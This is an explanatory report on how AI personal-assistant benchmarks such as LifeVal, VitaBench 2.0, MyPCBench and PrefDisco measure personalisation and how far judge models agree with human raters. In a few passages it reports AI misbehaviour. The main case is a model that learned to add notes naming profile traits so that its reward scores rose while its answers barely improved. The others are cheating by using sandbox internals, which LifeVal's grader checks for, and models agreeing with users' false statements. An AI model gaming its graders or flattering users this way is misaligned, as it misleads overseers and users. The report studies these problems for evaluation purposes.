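# Measuring whether AI personal assistants personalise and act proactively

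## What these assistants are and how their work is scored

An AI personal assistant is a language model that can use a person's apps, files and records to help them over time. Like any language model, it takes in and produces text, but it can also open a calendar, send an email or fill in a form, and it keeps notes from one week to the next. Developers compare assistants using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

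Most benchmarks measure whether the assistant completed the task. Newer ones also try to score personalisation and proactivity. Personalisation means fitting answers and actions to the user's profile, history and present situation. Proactivity means giving useful help beyond what the user explicitly asked for, including when the user has asked for nothing. Both are hard to score. The scorer is usually another language model applying written criteria, and it is an open question whether its verdicts match those of the users.

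### One request from start to finish

Suppose a parent types "Book Leo a dentist appointment for next week." The software around the model sends it this message and a list of tools, which are actions the model can call by name, such as searching the calendar or opening a web page. The model first outputs a call to search the assistant's memory, which stores information about the user. The search returns the facts that Leo is the user's eight-year-old son and that the family uses a practice on Mill Road. The software adds each result to the model's input before the model produces its next step.

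The assistant searches its memory a second time and finds a chat from March in which the parent mentioned Leo's Tuesday swimming lessons, which aren't in the calendar. It opens the practice's booking page in a browser and finds appointments on Tuesday at 4.15 and Thursday at 3.45. It proposes Thursday and waits for approval, because a booking commits the user to an appointment. The parent approves, and the assistant submits the form, adds a calendar entry and sends a one-line confirmation.

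An AI personal assistant consists of a model, tools, a memory and access to the user's accounts. That access distinguishes it from a chatbot. Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press story *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains the difference using email. A chatbot helps draft the message, while an agent could in theory read a coworker's note, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply.

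Memory is the least settled part. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemLens* that an agent's memory can hold old reasoning steps, retrieved documents and tool outputs as well as past dialogue. They argue that existing systems either keep nearly all of it or compress it into summaries without working out which records will be useful later. Redundant records then pile up around the useful ones. In the swimming example, the booking depends on the assistant finding one remark in months of chat.

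### What is on the market

Early enthusiasm in 2026 centred on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, reports that this enthusiasm had faded by late summer, when the startups Instinct and Town were winning users. Large companies then entered the market. Meta launched Muse on September 8 for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email, calendar or health information on command. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, explains that Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it, while a separate agent called Sentinel helps stop it from doing anything online that the user has not approved. Parvez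 (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that both Muse and Dot, OpenAI's rival product, can access emails, logins and calendar events. By the end of October, GrokBot, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Duet were also competing.

The makers advertise both of the qualities that the newer benchmarks try to measure, personalisation and proactivity. Meta's press release *Introducing Muse* promotes an assistant that learns from conversations and serves the person better over time. In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), the investor and blogger Siegler argues that unprompted help is what will keep people using this generation of assistants. People often don't ask for anything even when they can make any request, and Instinct addressed this by messaging new users from the start about what it could do. Siegler also warns that too many nudges, or suggestions that feel "creepy", will push people to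 switch the service off. These are one enthusiast's impressions after a few weeks of use, and only a test can settle whether the help is well fitted and well timed.

### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark consists of test cases. Each contains a task, some background about the user and a description of what a good result looks like. The assistant works on the task in a sandbox, a closed imitation of the user's apps in which mistakes have no consequences. A sandbox might include a mail server full of invented mail or a dummy booking site for the Mill Road practice. The software resets it before each run so that every assistant starts from the same state. The sandbox in *VibeLifeBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, has 22 mock services and its own clock. Tasks run over several simulated weeks, and many changes happen unannounced, so an assistant will notice them only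 if it checks again.

Some tasks need a user to answer the assistant's questions. Hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive, so many benchmarks use a simulated user, which is a language model playing the user's part. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei) gives its simulated user beliefs, desires and intentions, and generates a series of life events for it to react to.

While the assistant works, the software logs every message, tool call and result. A scorer then receives this log and the final state of the sandbox. Benchmark builders have three options for the scorer.

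A program can compare the final state with the one the test's author wrote down beforehand, checking, for example, that the practice's database now holds an appointment for Leo next week and that there is a matching calendar entry. Such checks are cheap and give the same answer every time. Human raters can weigh things nobody wrote down, but they are slow and cost money. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work, experts choose which output they prefer and explain their choice in writing. The third option is a judge, a language model that receives the record and a set of scoring criteria (often called a rubric) and returns a score. Most tests of personalisation and proactivity rely on judges because they read long records quickly.

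A program alone can't score this work. It can check a booking, which is a fact in a database that an author can specify in advance. An author who planted the swimming lesson can even add a check that the appointment avoids Tuesday afternoon. But that check can't distinguish an assistant that found the March chat from one that picked Thursday by luck, because both leave identical entries. Extras are even harder to score, because no author can list every extra that might be welcome, and the value of each depends on the person. A reminder to bring the insurance card is thoughtful for a parent who forgot it last time, but clutter for one who keeps the card on a phone.

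Using a judge does not remove the difficulty, because the judge also needs some basis for deciding what this parent would have liked. General criteria, such as "the answer anticipates the user's needs", leave nearly everything to the judge's own taste. The benchmark ETAPP adds key points, which list the specific things a good answer should do in each test case.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

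Anyone who uses a judge has to show that its scores can be trusted, usually by comparing some of them with people's scores for the same work. The same few statistics appear in many of these comparisons.

**Precision, recall and F1** apply when there are right and wrong moments to act. Say a week contains ten moments at which the user would welcome an offer of help. The assistant makes eight offers, and six fall on those moments. Precision is the share of offers that were right, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of right moments that the assistant caught, 6/10 = 0.60. F1 combines the two:

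F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. If 10 of a week's 100 possible moments warrant an offer and the assistant makes one at all 100, recall is 1.0 and precision is 0.10. Their plain average would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, which may be a poor choice where an unwanted interruption is worse for the user than a missed offer.

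**Cohen's kappa** measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Take 100 answers that a human and a judge each pass or fail:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 82 | 8 |
| Human fails | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But each passes 90% of everything, so two raters handing out passes at random at that rate would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was available above chance:

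kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this judge is nearly useless for finding bad answers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, used a real judge to score simulated conversations for their likely effect on people. That judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases, with a kappa of 0.667, which implies that chance alone would have given about 50% agreement. The raw agreement is almost the same as in the invented table, but the judge is far better. A percentage of agreement reported without kappa therefore deserves some suspicion, especially where nearly everything passes.

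**Correlation** suits scores on a scale. Pearson's coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If a human gives three answers 2, 4 and 6 out of ten and the judge gives them 5, 7 and 9, r is exactly 1, although the judge is three points too generous every time. A high correlation shows that the judge separates better work from worse. It doesn't show that the scores themselves are right. (A rank correlation does the same sum on the order of the answers instead of their scores.)

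The **Bland-Altman limits of agreement**, named after two statisticians, cover that gap by looking at the differences directly. Suppose a human scores five answers 3, 2, 4, 1 and 3 on a five-point scale, and the judge scores them 3, 4, 4, 3 and 4. Judge minus human gives 0, 2, 0, 2 and 1. The mean difference is 1, so the judge is a point too generous on average. The standard deviation of the differences, their typical spread around that mean, is also 1. The limits are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations:

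1 ± 1.96 × 1, or from −0.96 to 2.96

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall inside this range. An answer that a human would score 2 could therefore get almost any score from 1 to 5. Five answers are too few to estimate the limits well, but the calculation is the same for 500 answers.

### LifeVal, and how much it tests knowledge of the user

*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark for everyday help, combines these pieces. It draws on surveys of how people spend their time and what they would pay for a perfect digital assistant, and has 169 tasks in areas such as childcare, personal finance and government paperwork. The task writers drew on their own lives, and each had to have done the task several times and lived with the results for over a year. They supplied the request, their ChatGPT conversations and memories with identifying details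 removed, any files and extra facts the task needed, and the scoring criteria. Having users write the criteria matters because they know what would have suited them.

Two automated graders, both running on GPT-5.6, then review each run. The main one receives the request, the relevant history, the criteria, the assistant's answer and files, and a list of what changed in the sandbox during the run. It gives credit only for actions the assistant completed. The other looks for cheating, meaning any use of the sandbox's internal interfaces, and sets the score to zero if it finds any.

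LifeVal scores rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, released the following September. These figures come from *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum that extracted them from OpenAI's chart. Each score is an average of the points earned on the criteria, so 80.6% does not mean that four in five tasks were done correctly.

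To check the main grader, GPT-5.6, Yang and colleagues had seventeen people score 30 runs by GPT-5.5 with the same criteria. The human mean was 83.61% and the grader's was 84.20%, with a correlation of 0.864. The means are close enough to rule out a large overall bias on these runs, but they don't show how much the scores differed on individual runs, as Bland-Altman limits would. The sample is also small, and because it contains only GPT-5.5 runs, it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 is lenient towards its own work, which it also scores. Perhaps more important, the humans and the grader were both applying a list that the user had already written, which is much easier than deciding unaided what would have suited the user.

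LifeVal does test knowledge of the individual user, but its overall score is a weak guide to that knowledge. Removing past conversations and memories had only a small effect on performance. Removing the extra facts that the task writers had supplied directly lowered it far more, so the model was given much of the personal information in ready-to-use form. Yang and colleagues also examined the criteria that depended on a single source of personal information. The model met 55.8% of those that depended on directly supplied facts, 47.8% of those that depended on stored memories and 33.33% of those that depended on past conversations.

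Those three groups contain different criteria, and the ones tied to conversations may be harder. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers took the facts they had supplied directly and placed them in past conversations instead, and the score fell from 55.8% to 41.5%. The model often searched the history by keyword and missed what it needed. Its successes are also doubtful evidence that it can find facts in conversations. The researchers inspected the conversation-only criteria that the model had met on every attempt, and in each case the information was also available elsewhere in the task or could be guessed from the conversations' titles.

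LifeVal is much less useful for measuring proactivity. Every task opens with an explicit request, so an assistant that never starts a conversation could still earn full marks.

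## What it means to personalise, and how tests set it up

People use the word personalisation for at least four abilities, and an assistant can have one without the others. Take a user who orders food most Fridays and tips the driver. An assistant that can report the tip on last Friday's order recalls a fact from a single record. An assistant that works out that the user usually tips about 18% infers a preference, since it has to derive that rule from dozens of orders. If the user then asks what dinner for six would cost and the assistant includes the usual tip, it applies the preference in an answer. If it places the order and sets the tip to 18%, it applies the preference in an action.

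An assistant has less room for error when it acts than when it answers. A list of ten restaurants can contain something for everyone, and the user makes the final choice. A booking commits the user to one restaurant, so the assistant has to get every relevant preference right at once.

A model can also know a user's preference without following it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, found that models sometimes acknowledged the user's preference correctly and then recommended something that went against it. Such a model could still do well on a quiz about the user.

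### One request, two users

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant to book something for Saturday night in New Orleans. Ana once mentioned that she dislikes jazz, while Ben has been to a jazz club in every city he has visited. A famous jazz club would suit Ben but not Ana, even though they made the same request.

The test needs a request for which no single result satisfies both Ana and Ben. Otherwise, an assistant could book the same well-reviewed Creole restaurant for everyone and score 100% without knowing anything about them. Let *a* be the probability that an assistant with no knowledge of the user picks something Ana would accept, and *b* the same for Ben. Since no booking satisfies both, *a* + *b* is at most 1, and the assistant's average success rate, (*a* + *b*)/2, is at most 50%. With *k* users, no two of whom share an acceptable result, the limit is 1/*k*. An assistant that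 reliably exceeds this limit must be using something it knows about the user.

Benchmark builders rarely test each request with two users. Most look for requests where a generic answer fails. Zhao and colleagues use a version of Ana's case as an example, and they wrote all their questions so that a generic answer would probably violate the user's stated preference.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Now, Use Later*. They kept a preference only if a helpful assistant that didn't know it would plausibly do something else. For each one they wrote a later task, then ran it three times with an assistant that knew the preference and three times with one that didn't. They kept a task only if the informed assistant succeeded at least twice and the uninformed one failed at least twice. Of 340 preferences that had passed earlier screening, 284 ended up with a usable task. Eight leading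 models then scored between 62 and 77 points higher when the researchers supplied the relevant preference than when the models had to find it out themselves. The filter prevents models from succeeding with generic answers, but it also makes a large gap likely, so the gap's size reflects the choice of tasks as well as the models.

### Preferences stated in conversation

PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, is now mainly of historical interest because its published scores are for 2024 models. Each test gives the assistant a conversation in which the user reveals a preference, then unrelated chat from a public collection of real conversations, and finally a question. The unrelated chat can be as long as 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of preference and question on 20 everyday topics, and each preference comes in three forms. The user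 may state it outright, show it by accepting or rejecting options, or mention it in one sentence of a longer exchange about something else.

The assistant writes a free answer, and a judge makes four yes-or-no checks: whether the answer violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and is at all helpful. An answer passes if it is helpful and doesn't violate the preference, and the other two checks sort the failures by cause. The researchers read 200 of the judge's evaluations and found 5% wrong. In a version that is cheaper to run, the assistant chooses from four options, only one of which fits the preference. Its results correlated at 0.73 with those for free answers.

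Most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten turns of unrelated chat. Adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's stated preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on restaurant questions from 7% to 91%. Gemini could therefore find the preference but hadn't applied it without the reminder. After 300 turns, it scored 5% even with the reminder, which suggests that it failed to find the preference. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored 98% with the reminder after both 10 and 300 turns, but only 14% without it after 300.

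### Simulated users with rich profiles

A fixed transcript can't show how an assistant learns about someone during a conversation, so *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user. Each of its 1,500 profiles combines a real person's demographic details with matching preferences and summaries of earlier interactions with an assistant, both invented by a language model. The simulated user takes on one profile and brings the assistant one of 111 tasks, from setting an alarm to arranging a trip with a flight, a hotel and a rental car. After the conversation, a judge that has the profile decides whether the assistant completed the task and scores personalisation from 1 to 4.

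In trials with 50 of the profiles, seven models completed between 89% and 96% of the tasks that involved a single area of life, such as music or restaurants, but their personalisation scores ranged from only 1.93 to 2.32. The set-up partly explains these low scores. In this comparison, the assistants were told to personalise but had no profile or history, so they could use only what the simulated user happened to mention.

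The researchers then gave one of the models, Claude 3 Sonnet, more information about the user. Its score rose from 2.13 to 2.59 with the summaries of past interactions, but only to 2.16 with demographic details and 2.20 with the user's present situation, such as the location and time of day. Removing the instruction to personalise made almost no difference (2.16 without it). PrefEval's reminder helped because the preference was already in the conversation, but a reminder can't help much when the assistant has nothing to be reminded of.

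A score of 2 is hard to interpret. PersonaLens has no filter like that of Wu and colleagues, so a generic answer may earn a respectable score on some tasks. The judge was also less reliable on personalisation, where its average kappa with three people who rated 100 of the conversations was 0.52, compared with 0.78 for task completion. The three people agreed with one another more closely on personalisation, at 0.75, which suggests that the judge missed distinctions people could make fairly consistently.

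### Preferences scattered through daily records

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the assistant to act. Each of its 56 invented users has between 10 and 20 tasks, arranged in date order. The 819 tasks cover deliveries, local shops and restaurants, and travel. Between tasks, the assistant receives new chats with the user and new logs of searches, orders and reviews. The average user has about 41 preferences, and the records cover more than four years. Roughly a fifth of the activity is noise, such as idle browsing or an order placed for somebody else.

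The two-user test is built into the shops. Each task has one correct product, along with decoys that meet every condition in the request but clearly go against one of the user's preferences. The instructions for generating decoys specify famous brands, high ratings and competitive prices, so that an assistant that knows nothing about the user will prefer them. Under the same instructions, the correct product should come from a shop that is neither near the top of the list nor the best rated, although at least one finished task doesn't follow this rule.

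The simulated user in VitaBench 2.0 doesn't know the preferences being tested and replies "whatever" or "you decide" when the assistant asks about them. This keeps the simulated user from spoiling the test by revealing them, but it also prevents the assistant from learning them by asking, which is the easiest way to find out what somebody wants. A real person would usually answer, so most of these tasks measure how well the assistant uses records, which is only part of the skill of learning a user's preferences.

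In one task, a 26-year-old woman in Jinzhou craves something sweet and asks for a room-temperature bowl of *tong sui*, a Cantonese dessert soup, to be delivered to her home. She doesn't mention that she loves durian, wants delivery within 30 minutes and orders only from shops rated 4.3 or higher, so the assistant has to get those details from her records. Two shops sell a soup with the same name and description, "Cantonese durian tong sui", but one shop is rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. An assistant that takes into account her love of durian but not her rating rule has at best an even chance of picking the right shop.

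A judge marks each of the task's criteria as met or unmet. This is easier than rating personalisation from 1 to 4, because whether an order contains durian is a matter of fact. Each model attempted every task four times. The best model in the May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 66.4% of tasks and all four times on 33.7%. The last figure matters most to someone who wants to hand over their weekly orders and stop checking them. Chen and colleagues also examined the failures of two DeepSeek models and traced most of them to preferences the model had missed or neglected. Often the model had chosen something popular or highly rated instead.

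### A computer full of one person's records

VitaBench 2.0 delivers the relevant records to the assistant or to its memory, whereas on a real computer the assistant has to work out where to look. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Linux desktop with 17 imitation web apps, filled with the records of Michael Scott, the office manager in the American sitcom *The Office*. These include 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails and 402 food deliveries. The records agree with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in his bank account, calendar, airline bookings, email and chats.

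The assistant works from screenshots and can click, type and run commands. It starts with Michael's name, his email address and a list of the apps, and has to discover his habits itself. The researchers adapted 184 tasks from requests that OpenClaw users had discussed online. Some ask for a single fact, such as his airline loyalty tier. Others require the assistant to infer an answer ("What do I usually tip on food delivery?"), reconcile several sources (whether he can afford trips to both Jamaica and Barbados) or take an action such as making a payment. Each task has an average of 6.5 criteria. A judge reviews the whole run separately for each criterion, and a task counts as perfect only if the run meets all of them.

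These tasks vary in how far they test personalisation. The assistant can't guess Michael's usual tip, so it must find the answer in his records. But one of the actions asks the assistant to send Pam a hundred dollars after checking that she is in his contacts. The request specifies the amount and the recipient, so the right payment would be the same for any user who typed it. Actions of this kind make up 35% of the benchmark and mostly test whether the assistant can operate the apps.

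Claude Opus 4.6 led the June results, completing 55.4% of tasks perfectly. It inferred Michael's habits correctly in 82% of the 11 pattern tasks but succeeded in only 54% of the 13 lookups, though these figures are rough because there were so few tasks. The number of apps had a clearer effect, with Opus perfect on 66% of tasks that needed one app and 36% of those that needed seven or more. Across all six models, about three-quarters of the classified failures came from stopping too early or never opening a required app, while under 4% came from inventing facts about Michael. These counts suggest that failing to persist explains the difficulty at least as much as personalisation, which Jang and colleagues see as the source. The two explanations overlap, because a model that skips an app can miss the record that contains the preference.

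Newer scores are higher than those in the June paper. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table, had Claude Opus 4.8 in first place on July 15 with 62.0%, from runs of up to 200 steps. The June runs stopped after 100 turns. The leaderboard also lists GPT-5.5 at 45.1%, up from 29.3% in the paper, with the limit still at 100. A gain that large for the same model presumably comes from the software around it or from changes to the test, so scores from the paper and the leaderboard aren't directly comparable.

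### A profile handed over, or a history to search

OpenAI's LifeVal researchers found that a model did worse when they moved facts about the user from the task description into past conversations. In VitaBench 2.0, Chen and colleagues ran the same tasks with three kinds of access to the past. In the first, the assistant was given the full history. In the second, it kept its own summary of the user's preferences, up to about 4,000 tokens long, and rewrote it whenever new records arrived. In the third, it relied on a similarity search, which cuts the history into pieces and returns the eight closest in meaning to the request. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

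| Model | Full history | Own summary | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.0% | 23.1% | 20.5% |

The strongest models do best when given the full record and somewhat worse when they have to compress it. A summary helps the weaker models, probably because they have trouble finding the relevant information in the full record.

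The dessert order shows how a similarity search goes wrong. With the full history or its own summary, the assistant ordered from the shop rated 5.0. The similarity search for *tong sui* returned records that mentioned durian but missed the rule about shop ratings, because that rule doesn't resemble a request for dessert. The assistant ordered from the shop rated 4.0 without checking the rating, and told the user it remembered that she loved durian. On a later task the search missed the same rule, but the assistant passed because it happened to choose a shop rated 4.7.

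Finding a user's preferences is only part of the problem. The assistant must also apply them, which gets harder as more of them affect a decision. When Chen and colleagues gave models the true preferences for each task, scores improved, but the Claude models still averaged only 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%. Wu and colleagues' models did vastly better once they had the preference, but each of their tasks depended on only one, and a filter had already removed tasks that an informed assistant usually failed. An order in VitaBench 2.0 can depend on several preferences at once, and one mistake fails the whole order.

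### Preferences that change, conflict or depend on the situation

Preferences often change, though everything so far treats them as fixed. The average user in VitaBench 2.0 has about 48 preference changes. Three-quarters of them are additions, which an assistant can handle by adding notes. Removals and revisions are harder because the old evidence stays in the record. The woman in Jinzhou gave up spicy food for light Cantonese cooking in March, but in June the similarity search was still returning her old orders of hotpot and hot-and-sour noodles.

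Users announce some changes in their preferences. One tells the assistant that fruit tea has started to taste too sweet and that it should choose watermelon from now on. Users don't state other changes directly, as when someone wants lighter meals during an illness or no longer has the preferences that came with a pregnancy. Chen and colleagues deliberately include these unstated changes, which are realistic. But an assistant can only guess at them from circumstances, so missing one is more forgivable than ignoring a plain instruction.

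In a PrefEval experiment, models followed a user's preference more often when the user had stated a contradictory one earlier in the conversation than when it stood alone. Zhao and colleagues suspect that any extra talk of preferences draws the model's attention to them. The experiment covered only conflicts in which the latest statement should take precedence. If a vegetarian orders ribs for her brother, the order is more recent than anything she has said about meat, but the assistant should still treat her as a vegetarian. VitaBench 2.0 includes purchases for other people among its noise for this reason.

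Some preferences hold only in certain situations. One VitaBench 2.0 user drinks strong coffee in the morning but can tolerate only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. He asks the assistant to order a coffee for his meeting on the 26th but doesn't give the time. The assistant has to recall his preferences, notice that it can't apply them without knowing the time, and ask when the meeting starts. In tasks like this one, the simulated user does give a proper answer. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks, compared with 46.0% on ordinary tasks, and the DeepSeek models averaged 27.8%, compared with 44.1%.

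An assistant can pass by luck here too. The meeting turns out to be in the afternoon, and the listed criteria require a low-caffeine coffee delivered to his workplace. None requires the assistant to have asked, so an assistant that guessed right would meet them all. Testing one user in two situations, a variant of the two-user test, would address this. If the task is run again with a morning meeting, an assistant that always orders low-caffeine coffee will fail.

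### What invented people leave out

All the users in PersonaLens, VitaBench 2.0 and MyPCBench are invented, which protects privacy and gives the researchers a known right answer. It also makes the users more predictable than real people. The language model that wrote the PersonaLens profiles had to make each person's preferences consistent with their age and background, which favours typical preferences over unusual ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may also carry the model's cultural and social biases. An assistant that guessed from stereotypes might therefore do better with these users than with real ones. There is little sign of this so far, since demographic details alone barely raised the personalisation score.

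People wrote the preferences in VitaBench 2.0 by hand, and 92% of them belong to only one user. But 35 of the 56 users are in their twenties. MyPCBench has only one user, the TV character Michael Scott. A model may already know a good deal about him from its training data, but not details that appear in no episode, such as his average tip over 402 food deliveries. Jang and colleagues also point out that his records contain nothing very sensitive, so the benchmark can't show how an assistant handles material such as a medical letter or a private quarrel.

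The biggest omission is the user's own opinion of the result. Real preferences are flexible, and the woman in Jinzhou might happily accept a shop rated 4.2 if it were the only one open with durian soup. But VitaBench 2.0 sets her minimum at exactly 4.3 and instructs its judge to disregard any compromise on the details of an order. A late delivery therefore fails even if the simulated user says it is fine.

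## Judging whether an answer suits one particular person

VitaBench 2.0 can fail an order that its simulated user accepts, whereas a real customer would decide whether the order was acceptable. Personalisation is difficult to score because whether an answer suits a user depends on what that user wants, and the judge isn't the user. The judge must therefore either be told what the user wants or infer it.

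Few people would reject either premise outright, but both need qualifying.

### Whose preferences set the standard

An assistant that agrees with a user's factual mistake isn't serving them better, so *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) scores correctness separately from how well an answer suits the user. It tested 21 models on questions from ten existing benchmarks, mostly tests of reasoning. The models answered 65.2% correctly when given no information about the user, and 61.8% when given a full description of the user's preferences to follow. Scoring only how well answers suited the user could have hidden that drop.

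A preference can also be real but irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. Fast tracks would match the profile but keep the user awake. An answer suits the user if it gives them what they want from this request, and a stored profile is only evidence of what that is.

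As for the second premise, a judge with ordinary good taste might come close enough if most people want much the same things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) partly supports this. It tests whether reward models, which score answers and are often used to train other models, can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Models that saw no user profile still did better than chance, probably because personal and general preferences overlap. But existing reward models fell well short of the near-perfect accuracy that the benchmark allows, and larger models were not always more accurate. On questions about society and culture, for example, InternLM's 7-billion-parameter reward model was right 75% of the time and its 20-billion-parameter version 67%.

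Outside human raters have no direct access to the user's preferences either, as Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*. When a judge agrees with such raters, it reads the evidence about the user as other strangers do. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the judge agrees with the user.

The remaining option is to infer the person's preferences from their chat logs. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model list facts about users from their logs, then asked hired annotators whether the logs supported each one. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. The most common error was overgeneralising, such as deciding that somebody "is learning French" from one translation request. Another was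 treating details of a task as facts about the user, such as crediting a user with five years in marketing because of a fictional cover letter. The annotators' judgements are not very reliable, since their agreement was low (kappa = 0.31). Still, a judge that infers preferences this way may assess the assistant against preferences the user doesn't have.

Adding more language models as judges may not help, because they could all make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues also asked people and five language models which facts about a user should influence the answer to a new request. The models selected 20–40% more facts than the people did, and agreed strongly with one another.

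### When an answer uses too much of the profile

An assistant over-personalises when it brings in details about the user that don't matter to the request. If a marathon runner asks how to unclog a sink, advice about pacing the job like a race is over-personalised. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for three faults: irrelevant personal details, agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, and near-identical answers to different questions because the assistant keeps drawing on the same memories. The benchmark has 1,700 test cases built around 20 speakers from a collection of long conversations. A judge scores the first two faults, and a program scores repetition as one minus the average similarity between answers.

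Adding a memory to a model lowered its overall score by 26% to 61%. Part of that drop is automatic, because a model without a memory has no personal details to bring into answers where they are irrelevant. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without a memory and 38.0 with a memory system called MemU. The results on false statements are more informative, because a model can agree with a false statement with or without a memory. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 for resisting false statements without a memory, but 38.6 with a plain similarity search over past conversations.

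A benchmark that tests only recall would miss all this and might rank the worse system higher. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system MemOS scored 77.9 on a recall benchmark, compared with 48.7 for similarity search. On OP-Bench, where higher is better, MemOS scored 41.9 and similarity search scored 56.0.

A judge can reward over-personalisation, giving credit for a familiar manner with no knowledge behind it. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A judge scored the result 1.78 for personalisation, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary answer. The direction of the gap is clear enough, but its size is hard to interpret because *APM* describes the scale as running from 1 to 10, which can't be right if an answer scored 0.81.

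Models can learn this trick in training. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model, trained with a reward model, that began adding a short note after its answers naming traits from the user's profile. Its scores rose sharply although the answers had hardly improved, and superficial cues fooled even a judge. In the same study, a scorer was harder to fool when it had to write a short critique before giving a number.

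Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people. Their annotators found personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while the judges gave inflated scores that matched the human ratings poorly. But the annotators were rating answers meant for somebody else, and the actual users might have valued the personalisation more, or found it more intrusive.

Judges do much better when they are told which preferences matter. Feng and colleagues label each preference according to whether the assistant should ignore it, take it into account or let it determine the answer. When the right label was "ignore", people chose it 86% of the time, while four models chose it between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-4.1 at 28%. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 as a judge, giving it the correct label and a list of named errors, such as restricting suggestions to the user's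 favourites. Its severity ratings agreed with those of two people at a weighted kappa of 0.87, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Those people followed the same written guidelines, so the figure doesn't show that users would find the same errors annoying. It does suggest that GPT-4.1 could recognise a misused preference when it didn't have to decide whether the preference applied.

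### Writing the preference into each score level

Li and colleagues write the user's standard into the description of each score the judge can give. In one example, a reader's preference for simple terminology is recorded as a 2 for "terminology complexity". For this reader, an answer full of jargon scores 1, a mostly accessible answer that occasionally uses an unnecessary technical term scores 3, and an answer in plain language throughout scores 5.

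Suppose this reader asks about a blood test. "Elevated ALT indicates hepatocellular injury" would score 1. "Your liver is releasing extra enzymes, perhaps because of hepatic steatosis" would score about 3, and "Something is irritating your liver, and too much fat in it is a common cause" would score 5. A liver specialist would have different score levels, and the first sentence might score 5 on those. For either reader, the judge can compare the answer with a description instead of working out what the reader would like. ETAPP, whose judge also gives a personalisation score, uses key points for a similar purpose.

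The judge scores each relevant preference separately, and a weighted average combines the results:

PrefAlign = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here g is the score for one preference and w is its weight, meaning its share of the total importance. The weights add up to 1.

One of the benchmark's invented users is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi, who needs help with a puzzle about how many students at a party like to dance. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved it correctly in numbered steps and checked the result. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored the answer 2.82 out of 5 for how well it suited her. Ten of her 23 preferences got the lowest score, including those for gardening analogies, storytelling and references to Vietnamese culture. The gardening preference has an importance of 4, and the importances of all 23 add up to 92. A comparison with a herb bed that raised the gardening score from 1 to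 5 would have added 4 × 4/92, or 0.17 points, to the overall score.

A woman like Lan might enjoy that comparison, but nobody can ask her, because language models generated her, her preferences and the score levels. A simulated user that rates answers has the same weakness. If the criteria include over-personalisation, a judge that applies them faithfully will reward it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study over-personalisation.

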